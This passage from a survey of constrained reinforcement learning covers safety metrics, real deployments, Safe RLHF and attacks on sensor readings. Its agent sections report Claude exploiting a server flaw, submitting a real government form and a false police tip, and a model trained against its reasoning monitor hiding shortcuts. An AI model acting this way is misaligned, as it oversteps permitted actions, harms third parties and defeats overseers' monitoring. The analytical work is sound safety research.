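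No method came close to zero violations on the four goal and pushing tasks. The highest share of episodes without violations was 93 per cent, for CPO on a pushing task where its return was negative. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards when such a policy is deployed. They tested only the learned policies, assuming that training takes place where violations do no harm.

Some of the existing methods were also tested with a looser limit of 15. Violations increased on both the easier and the harder tasks. Returns hardly changed on the easier tasks and rose modestly on the harder ones.

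### What an average cost hides

The average cost combines how often something goes wrong with how bad it is when it does:

average cost = (share of unsafe episodes) × (average cost of an unsafe episode)

In the table above, SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian have almost the same average cost, and both would meet the usual limit of 25. But SB-TRPO had violations in 32 per cent of episodes, compared with 21 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian, whose episodes with violations had higher costs. TRPO-Lagrangian is therefore safer if a single contact wrecks the robot, but the two are about equally safe if the damage grows with the length of contact.

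The safe reward, which counts an unsafe episode as 0, can also mislead. FOCOPS has the highest safe reward in the table, although two thirds of its episodes were unsafe. When a method's returns are negative, a violation improves its score.

Another problem is that Safety Gym's standard comparison combines different kinds of danger into one cost. One step on a wrong button counts as much as one step in contact with a moving object. A robot that stands in a forbidden area for 20 steps has the same cost as one that breaks 20 vases, if each breakage takes one step. The software also provides a cost for each kind of danger, which researchers could report separately.

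A fair test of a safe learning method should report at least:

- the return and average cost of the final policy, with confidence intervals from five or more seeds;
- the share of episodes with any violation, the share over the limit, and the average cost of those episodes;
- the cost rate and the cumulative violation during training, including any data collected beforehand;
- the scores of an agent that does nothing and of one that ignores cost, to show whether the task is worth doing and whether the limit matters;
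- the settings that the researchers tried for each method, with similar effort for all of them.

The number of test episodes also limits what testers can conclude. Tomilin and colleagues evaluated final policies over 128 episodes. A policy that completes all 128 without a violation could still have a true rate of unsafe episodes as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 is unsafe would take about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

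## How have these methods fared on real machines and in language models?

Operators of real systems can rarely run the thousands of test episodes that a simulator allows. Most published accounts of deployments also come from the organisations that built the systems. These accounts show what worked at particular sites but are weak evidence of how often such projects fail.

### Collecting taxes in New York

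In December 2009, New York State's tax department began using a constrained Markov decision process to decide how to collect overdue taxes. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes the algorithm, and *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports the results.

The state consists of roughly 200 facts about a taxpayer's history. The actions include writing, telephoning, issuing a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's assets), serving a levy (an order to a bank or other third party to hand over money), moving the case to another office and doing nothing. The reward is the money collected. The agent has to look ahead because the law requires a warrant before a levy, so part of a warrant's value comes from the levy it allows later.

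The system has two kinds of limit. Staff hours and caps on each type of action restrict what the department can do in total. About 300 legal and business rules, which people wrote in advance, serve as an action filter for each case. For example, they forbid a levy on anyone without a valid warrant.

The agent learned from about a million records of past cases, without experimenting on taxpayers. It repeated two steps. First, a regression estimated the long-term value of each action for groups of similar taxpayers. Then a linear program allocated the actions among the groups to collect as much as possible within the limits, and its solution fed into the next regression. In one group, the final policy allotted 5,103 warrants and took no action in 152 cases.

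Revenue rose by $83 million, or 8 per cent, from 2009 to 2010, compared with 2 to 4 per cent in a typical year. The department also issued 9 per cent fewer warrants and served 3 per cent fewer levies, and collected more money from each. Miller and colleagues argue that staff shortages and an unusually good 2009 should have made an increase harder. This supports their case, but the comparison covers only two years and has no control group.

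### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling systems provide better evidence, including a rare case of an agent exploring on real equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent, BCOOLER, that ran the chillers at a university and at a commercial building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and flow rates. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

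The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It chose each action in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action constraints.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the constrained readings for each combination.
3. The agent discarded a combination if a predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, broke a limit.
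4. It usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it explored, and uncertainty then counted in an action's favour.

Suppose a water temperature must stay at or below 7 °C and the margin is one standard deviation. A combination with a predicted temperature of 6.5 °C passes if the networks' standard deviation is 0.3 °C, but not if it is 0.6 °C. The agent therefore explored only actions that had passed both checks. The building's management system ran its own safety checks and could change the agent's commands, and operators could return control to the conventional controller.

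The agent retrained every day on data that included its own latest experience, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as trained offline. The agent's experience turned out to be essential. The conventional controller had produced about ten times as much data but nearly always chose the same settings, so the networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the weather and the load. Luo and colleagues eventually discarded that controller's data and trained only on the agent's.

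For three months at each site, BCOOLER and the conventional controller took turns, mostly on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It met the constraints on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did. The operators tolerated small violations of these constraints, so the test does not show that the method would suit a plant where one violation causes serious damage.

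Writing down the constraints was also hard. The facility managers could easily recognise bad situations but had never had to list them all. Some of their rules contradicted each other and left the agent with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the conventional controller did routinely, and the team relaxed them. The team also used a hand-written rule instead of the learned model to set the number of chillers, because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

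Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy entirely on a data centre's operating logs and then let it control the cooling there. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without violating a safety or operational constraint. This is a strong result for a working data centre, but 2,000 hours is only 83 days. If violations occur independently, the true rate could still be as high as about 13 a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

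The best-known claim in this field is less well documented. In 2016, Google reported that neural network recommendations had cut its data centres' cooling energy by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. The economics survey does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one that cools Google's data centres.

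Few deployments have used the constrained algorithms that dominate the research. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* identifies one real-world case that explicitly used a Lagrangian method, in experiments that lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms.

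### Robots that learn before and after deployment

Most learning robots acquire their policies in a simulator and do not change them afterwards. Liu and colleagues wanted a robot arm to keep improving while playing real air hockey, where it has to strike a puck hard without exceeding its physical limits. Their constraint-manifold method redefines the actions so that even random ones satisfy the constraints. The method had previously run only policies that were fully trained in advance, but in the air-hockey work the robot fine-tuned its policy on the real table. The researchers had supplied the robot's dynamics and constraints beforehand.

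The surgical robot trained with Recovery RL and the race car trained with SBSRL also learned on the real machine, but in tasks where a few violations or light collisions were acceptable.

In 2024, Tairan He and colleagues presented Agile But Safe, a system for a four-legged robot that runs among obstacles at up to about 3 metres per second. One policy runs fast, and a second takes over when a learned estimate predicts a collision. The team trained both policies and the estimate in simulation, then used them on the real robot without further training. The design resembles Recovery RL, but the collisions during training were simulated, so they damaged no hardware.

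A legged robot can also learn to walk without a simulator. In 2022, Philipp Wu and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, starting on its back, to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. It learned a model of its own movements and practised within that model between real steps. The experiment was possible because a small robot can fall many times without serious damage. A full-sized humanoid working near people would need far more protection.

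### Why most policies stop learning before deployment

One reason is that learning requires a lot of data. BCOOLER collected about 300 samples a day. At one step every five minutes, the 500 million steps that each agent took in the CRAX benchmark would take about 4,750 years. A legged robot that acts 50 times a second would still need 116 days without a break. A simulator can run many copies of the machine at once, faster than real time.

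Safety is another reason to train in a simulator. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company did so because a cooling policy learning online could breach service requirements or let temperatures become unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) also warns that trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down.

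A frozen policy is also easier to approve, because the policy that engineers test is the one that will run. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes three steps towards deploying such a policy. Operators first train the policy and develop its guardrails in a simulator. The policy then runs in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions from live data, but the system only records them and does not carry them out. Finally, it controls a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode is safe, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to the policy's decisions, so the last step still carries some risk.

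In many plants, reinforcement learning also sits above a conventional controller instead of replacing it. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which the learned policy sets economic targets and a model-based controller below it enforces the constraints. Similarly, in New York, a learned policy chose among actions that fixed rules permitted.

The demand for agents that explore safely on live equipment is therefore narrower than the amount of research might suggest. Engineers who have a good simulator or varied records can avoid exploring on live equipment. They need such agents when they have neither, or when conditions change. BCOOLER had no accurate simulator, and its records were too uniform. Its chillers also lost efficiency as dirt built up, and its sensors drifted. Small experiments worked there, inside limits that people had set and could revise.

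### A cost limit for language models

Unlike physical machines, language models do little harm when they violate constraints during ordinary training, because a dangerous answer is then only text on a laboratory computer. Developers can therefore let a model produce bad answers and learn from them before it is put into use.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model is then trained to write answers that score highly. However, a single preference score combines helpfulness and harmlessness. A detailed answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is helpful to the person asking but harmful to others, and raters may weigh these differently.

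In 2023, Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University introduced Safe RLHF, which separates the two aims. Raters judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately. A reward model learns to score helpfulness, and a cost model learns to score harm. The cost model has to learn more than a ranking, because even the less harmful of two answers may be unacceptable. Raters therefore also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the training pushes the cost C above 0 for unsafe answers and below 0 for safe ones. Zero then serves as a natural limit:

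maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ 0

Safe RLHF solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which rises when the average cost is too high. The score that the language model tries to increase is

(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a dangerous answer has R = 6 and C = 4, and a polite refusal has R = 1 and C = −2. With λ = 0, their scores are 6 and 1, so the model learns to give the dangerous answer. With λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 1.5, and it learns to refuse. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the scores from growing as λ rises.

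Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, and the judges also found the final model more helpful. Fixed weights for harm worked less well than the adjustable multiplier. These results are dated, because the model was far weaker than current ones and started from an unusually high rate of harmful answers.

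Safe RLHF-V (2025) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text, and reported improvements of 34.2 per cent in safety and 34.3 per cent in helpfulness. In the same year, Yaswanth Chittepu and colleagues addressed the uncertainty in the average cost. Their method trains the model against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, then tests it on separate data and accepts it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. This controls the probability of accepting a model whose average cost is too high, but the limit still applies to an average.

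### Limits on each answer

Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of dangerous ones. Suppose a model's answers to nine prompts each have a cost of −3, and its answer to a tenth has a cost of 20. The average is −0.7, so the model meets Safe RLHF's constraint even though one answer in ten is dangerous. Making the nine safe answers more cautious would lower the average without changing the tenth.

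Xiyue Peng and colleagues call this effect safety compensation. Their 2025 method, Rectified Policy Optimization, instead imposes the limit on every prompt, in effect replacing each cost C with max(0, C) before averaging. In the example, the nine safe answers contribute 0 and the dangerous one still contributes 20, so the average is 2 and the model can meet the constraint only by making the tenth answer safe.

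OpenAI moved in a similar direction in training GPT-5, as it reported in August 2025. A grader scores each answer for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. An answer with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, though a partly safe answer can still get some if it is very helpful. The safety requirement applies to each answer, so safe answers to other prompts cannot make up for an unsafe one. The method has no limit or multiplier, so it is not a constrained Markov decision process.

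The limit can also be enforced while the model writes. InferenceGuard, which Xiaotong Ji and colleagues presented in 2025, does this by adapting the idea behind Sauté RL. It leaves the language model unchanged and tracks the remaining safety budget as the answer grows. At intervals, it estimates the future reward and cost of several possible continuations and prioritises those that can finish within the budget. The researchers reported safe answers to more than 90 per cent of test prompts with Alpaca-7B and to all of them with the model that Safe RLHF had produced. The search takes extra computation for every answer, and the theory's near-certain guarantee concerns the cost model's score, which may be wrong.

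### Agents that act on live systems

When a language model can use tools, its mistakes during training or testing can have effects beyond the text it produces. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's language model, Claude, took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The cases occurred in the company's own tests and internal work, not in use by customers. Anthropic judged that they had minimal real-world impact.

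Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the server, and used the flaw to finish its calculations. In another evaluation, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In other cases, Claude reached paid data with access tokens that the websites exposed to visitors. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning the model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

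In the case that drew most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. BCOOLER's facility managers also found it hard to list every prohibited action beforehand, but they could watch the results and correct the list. Anthropic, by contrast, did not discover the tip until 28 September. The police system had marked the tip as spam, but the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

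Anthropic responded mainly by isolating the environment. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and it extended this to all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Meta made the same choice for its cooling policy, letting the agent make its mistakes where they could not reach the real system. Anthropic is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

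Anthropic also uses a form of action filter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written about earlier incidents, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company tested its current blocking measures on the reported incidents, and they stopped every one. This test was necessary, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of behaviour, since the developers already knew what to look for.

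Isolation works for tests that can run offline, but it cannot protect a deployed agent that has to use the web. The October report announced no change to web access in Claude's customer products.

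## Why can an agent that meets its constraint still do harm?

An agent can meet its constraint and still do harm because the constraint limits only the events that its cost function counts. Similarly, when Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions contained no rule against submitting forms. Even with a well-chosen cost function, an agent that stayed within its limit in training may exceed it once conditions change, and some harms are too rare to show up in any practical amount of testing.

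### Harm that the cost does not record

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated road on which each time step above 10 kilometres per hour has a cost of 1. Hitting something or leaving the road ends the episode but has no cost. A car that never exceeds 10 kilometres per hour can therefore crash and still satisfy a cost limit of zero.

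A crash can help an agent stay within its limit, because a shorter episode leaves fewer steps on which to incur cost. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1. A drone that is unsafe on a tenth of its steps incurs a cost of 30 over a full episode of 300 steps. If it is unsafe on a quarter of its steps but crashes after 80, it incurs a cost of only 20. Fan and colleagues saw this effect when they disturbed the sensor readings of a simulated drone. As the disturbances grew, the share of unsafe steps rose from 9 to 26 per cent and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 per cent. Beyond a certain size, larger disturbances therefore lowered the total cost. In a test with a real robot, the researchers counted every step left in the episode after the robot went off the track as a violation, which removes the advantage of crashing early.

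### Do constraints only move the problem?

A designer can close such a gap only after noticing it. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that this was the main objection to constraints among researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its users intend. A reward that looks right can lead to harmful behaviour, so many of these researchers try to learn the objective from people instead of writing it by hand. A constrained problem still needs a reward, and usually a cost as well. If the designer gets the cost wrong, the agent may be unsafe, so critics argue that constraints move the alignment problem around without solving it.

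Ray and colleagues replied that an agent can learn a cost from human data with the same techniques used to learn a reward. Safe RLHF later did this with people's labels of harmful answers. Ray and colleagues also expected costs to transfer better between tasks, and they conjectured that separating things to do from things to avoid makes safety requirements easier to learn, because the algorithm has fewer possibilities to search.

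Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tests part of this conjecture by inferring a cost from demonstrations of safe behaviour. The algorithm trains an agent to earn the task's reward, compares the states it visits with those the demonstrator visits, and assigns a high cost to states that only the agent visits. It then retrains the agent with that cost and repeats the comparison. If the robot vacuum cleaner takes the short route along the stairs and a person steering it never does, the stairs probably carry a danger that the reward leaves out. But the agent may also just drive badly, in which case harmless squares where it gets stuck will get a high cost too. Dangers that neither the agent nor the person goes near don't show up in the data.

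Fan and colleagues inferred a cost for each of several simulated robots from 20 recorded episodes. They then used these costs to choose small errors in the robots' sensor readings, so a large number of actual violations means that the inferred cost had located real danger. For comparison, they also tried random errors, and errors based on costs that they had learned from shuffled data. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode:

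| Sensor errors | Car, circling | Car, running | Drone, circling | Drone, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Based on a shuffled cost | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Based on the inferred cost | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The inferred cost did better than the shuffled one on all four tasks, so safe behaviour reveals something about what is dangerous. In 11 pairings of controllers for the same task, a cost inferred from one controller's behaviour was typically about as effective against the other as a cost inferred from the other's own behaviour.

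The method was weakest when violations were rare. On the car's running task, only about one step in 2,000 broke a rule, so 6,000 steps would contain about three violations. For one pair of controllers on this task, the method failed with each controller's own demonstrations but worked when the researchers swapped the demonstrations.

These results support a modest version of the reply to the critics. An algorithm can learn a prohibition from one controller and apply it to another that does the same task. Fan and colleagues did not test transfer to a different task, the case that matters most for the conjecture. Constraints spare the designer from deciding how much reward a violation is worth, but the critics are right that constraints do not help decide which events should count as violations.

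### Training that hides the evidence

Sometimes designers know which behaviour they want to prevent, but the training acts on a sign of that behaviour instead. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task. Google's October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which the training signal acted directly on the written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

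Features of the answers that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common during the run, so the model did not take fewer shortcuts overall. If shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would still have seen a large improvement.

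This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the silence. As a remedy, Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, as explained in a passage from the same report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

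Another remedy, applied before reinforcement learning, is to train models to report their shortcuts. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to state when a hint in the prompt had influenced its answer. They then rewarded it for wrong answers that such hints pointed to. After this training, undetected shortcuts made up 6 per cent of its responses, compared with 88 per cent for a model without this preparation. The prepared model still took shortcuts, but it mentioned the influence of the hints 94 per cent of the time. If developers then penalised these reports, they could easily bring back the silence that Google observed.

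### Changed machines and new surroundings

A policy that meets its cost limit under training conditions can exceed it when those conditions change. In the two-action example, the best policy exactly meets the limit of 1. If wear on the machine later raises the cost of the risky action from 4 to 6, the same policy has an expected cost of 1.5. The Lagrange multiplier would have risen in response during training, but the policy is fixed once training ends.

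New surroundings can have the same effect without any change to the machine. Suppose a robot has a cost of 15 in tidy rooms and 100 in cluttered ones, and a tenth of its training rooms are cluttered. Its average cost is 23.5, which meets a limit of 25. In a building where half the rooms are cluttered, its average cost is 57.5. Safety Gym varies its layouts but draws the training and test layouts from the same distribution. In the main CRAX comparison, each policy also trained and ran at the same difficulty level. Good scores on such tests do not show that a policy will remain safe in a more cluttered place.

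*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work on changed conditions focused on reward and rarely examined whether safety constraints still hold. It tests diabetes treatment on patients whose physiology differs from that in training. A shield that checked the policy's actions during use improved the clinical measures of safety without retraining the policy. But the shield has to predict how the new patient will respond, so it needs up-to-date information about that patient. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with the harder case in which the agent cannot observe what has changed.

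### Small errors in what the agent observes

Sensor errors can also cause harm, even when the machine and its surroundings stay the same. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why constrained policies are vulnerable to such errors. A policy that gets more reward than the best feasible policy must break the cost limit, and the paper calls such a policy tempting. Where tempting policies exist, the best feasible policy reaches the cost limit, so it has no margin for error.

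In the two-action example, if a sensor fault makes the agent take the risky action half the time, its expected reward rises from 4 to 6 and its expected cost from 1 to 2. An operator who watched only the reward would conclude that the agent had improved.

The possible damage depends on how abruptly the policy reacts to what it observes. Liu and colleagues prove that one faulty reading raises the expected discounted cost by at most

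2Lε [ pC + γC / (1 − γ) ]

Here ε is the size of the error, and L is the most the policy's action probabilities can change per unit of error. C is the highest cost per step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C = 1, p = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1 × (1 + 99) = 10. The term with p accounts for only 1 per cent of the bound with these numbers, although Liu and colleagues read it as a reason to keep away from unsafe states. Halving L halves the whole bound, so a policy that responds smoothly to its sensors is much easier to protect.

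In one set of experiments, researchers trained simulated robots with a PID-controlled multiplier until the policies had few or no violations, then searched for the most harmful sensor errors within a small range. For a car that had to run between two boundaries below a speed limit, these errors raised the average cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. Training with random sensor noise did not help, as the cost under the worst errors was still about 184.

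Training against the harmful errors themselves worked much better. It reduced the car's cost under attack to less than 0.1, although its reward without errors fell by about 10 per cent. A drone that flew in circles lost more, about half of its reward, and some of the protected policies still had average costs of around 10.

Fan and colleagues (2026) reported less encouraging results. Their attacks used no knowledge of the controller's internals, only recordings of its safe behaviour and practice in a matching simulator. With the largest errors reported for each task, average costs rose from about 1 or less to between 12 and 257. On the car's circling task, two policies trained against harmful errors had costs of 65 and 67, compared with 97 for an ordinary policy. On the drone's running task, policies trained in the same two ways had higher costs than the ordinary policy, at 108 and 210 compared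 with 66.

A method that penalises the policy for reacting strongly to small changes did better. Its best version reduced these costs to 0.8 for the car and 0 for the drone, but such protection roughly halved the drone's return in normal conditions. Liu and colleagues had found this kind of method weaker than training against attacks. Both rankings are uncertain. They may differ because the errors were two to four times as large in Fan and colleagues' comparison, or by chance, because that comparison used only one trained policy for each defence.

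Extra caution also helped. Some cars trained with FOCOPS scored 7 to 15 per cent lower on the reward scale than the ordinary car, but they had no violations under small and medium errors. With the largest errors, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary car. A designer can get a similar margin by training with a stricter limit than the application requires.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Without interference, it exceeded its speed limit on 4.2 per cent of steps, within its budget of 5 per cent. Under attack, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs. With random errors of the same size, it stayed on the track in all five runs. The researchers changed the processed sensor data inside the software, so an attacker would need access to that software. The test does not show that anyone could fool the camera from outside. But in the table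 above, random errors raised the running drone's unsafe steps from none to 129 per episode.

### Hidden dangers and other learners

Even perfect sensors may not show everything that matters. Suppose a person stands behind a closed door in one episode out of ten, and a robot incurs a cost of 1 if it pushes the door open fast and hits someone. If the robot could see through the door, it would push fast only when nobody was there, but since it can't, it has to act the same way in both cases. A limit of 0.1 on expected cost allows it to push fast every time and hit every person who stands there.

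A limit of zero would force the robot to open the door slowly, if the designer has made that action available. In other tasks, an agent can remember earlier observations or take an action that reveals more before it commits itself. Learning to do this from camera images is still difficult, and Tomilin and colleagues describe safe learning from pixels as largely unsolved.

An agent that meets its constraint can still do harm when other agents are learning too, because their behaviour changes during training. For example, two robots share a narrow doorway and collide if both enter at once. Each enters with probability 0.1, independently of the other, so they collide 1 per cent of the time, and the limit is 5 per cent. Each robot calculates that it could enter half the time, since 0.5 × 0.1 is 5 per cent. If both make this change, they collide 25 per cent of the time, although either change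 alone would have met the limit.

If the robots update in turn, the second can account for the first one's new behaviour. The first then enters half the time, the second stays at one time in ten, and together they meet the limit exactly. This is safe but unfair, and it requires each robot to have information about what the other is doing. Kushwaha and colleagues describe several algorithms for such problems, including an extension of Constrained Policy Optimization to several agents, but they call the area young. Three of the five open problems they propose for the whole field involve several agents.

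### Harm too rare to measure

Suppose that the designer has chosen the right cost and nothing changes after training. Someone still has to show that serious accidents are rare enough. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

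(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the true rate is at most one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

Three million ten-minute trips would keep one vehicle busy for 57 years. A fleet of 1,000 could complete them in three weeks, but the trips would then hardly be independent. If accidents happen only on icy roads, three million trips in mild weather provide no evidence about them. The record also applies only to the policy that produced it. An agent that keeps learning has a slightly different policy after every update, so strictly speaking its trip count must restart each time.

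Such a test is also hard to pass. A vehicle with a true failure rate of one in two million trips is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing three million trips without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 28 million.

Testers can save a lot of effort if they know when failures occur. If a vehicle can fail only on ice, and one trip in 1,000 is icy, they need to show a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 on ice. About 3,000 icy trips are enough, and many of these can be run in a simulator if it models ice well. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the vehicle cannot fail in other conditions.

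Engineers can also test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If a policy proposes a dangerous action on at most one trip in 1,000, and a filter misses at most one dangerous action in 1,000, then a dangerous action gets past both on at most about one trip in a million. Roughly 3,000 successful trials of each safeguard could support the two individual rates. But if the policy and the filter rely on the same camera, a fault that makes the policy drive at a person may also keep the filter from detecting the person.
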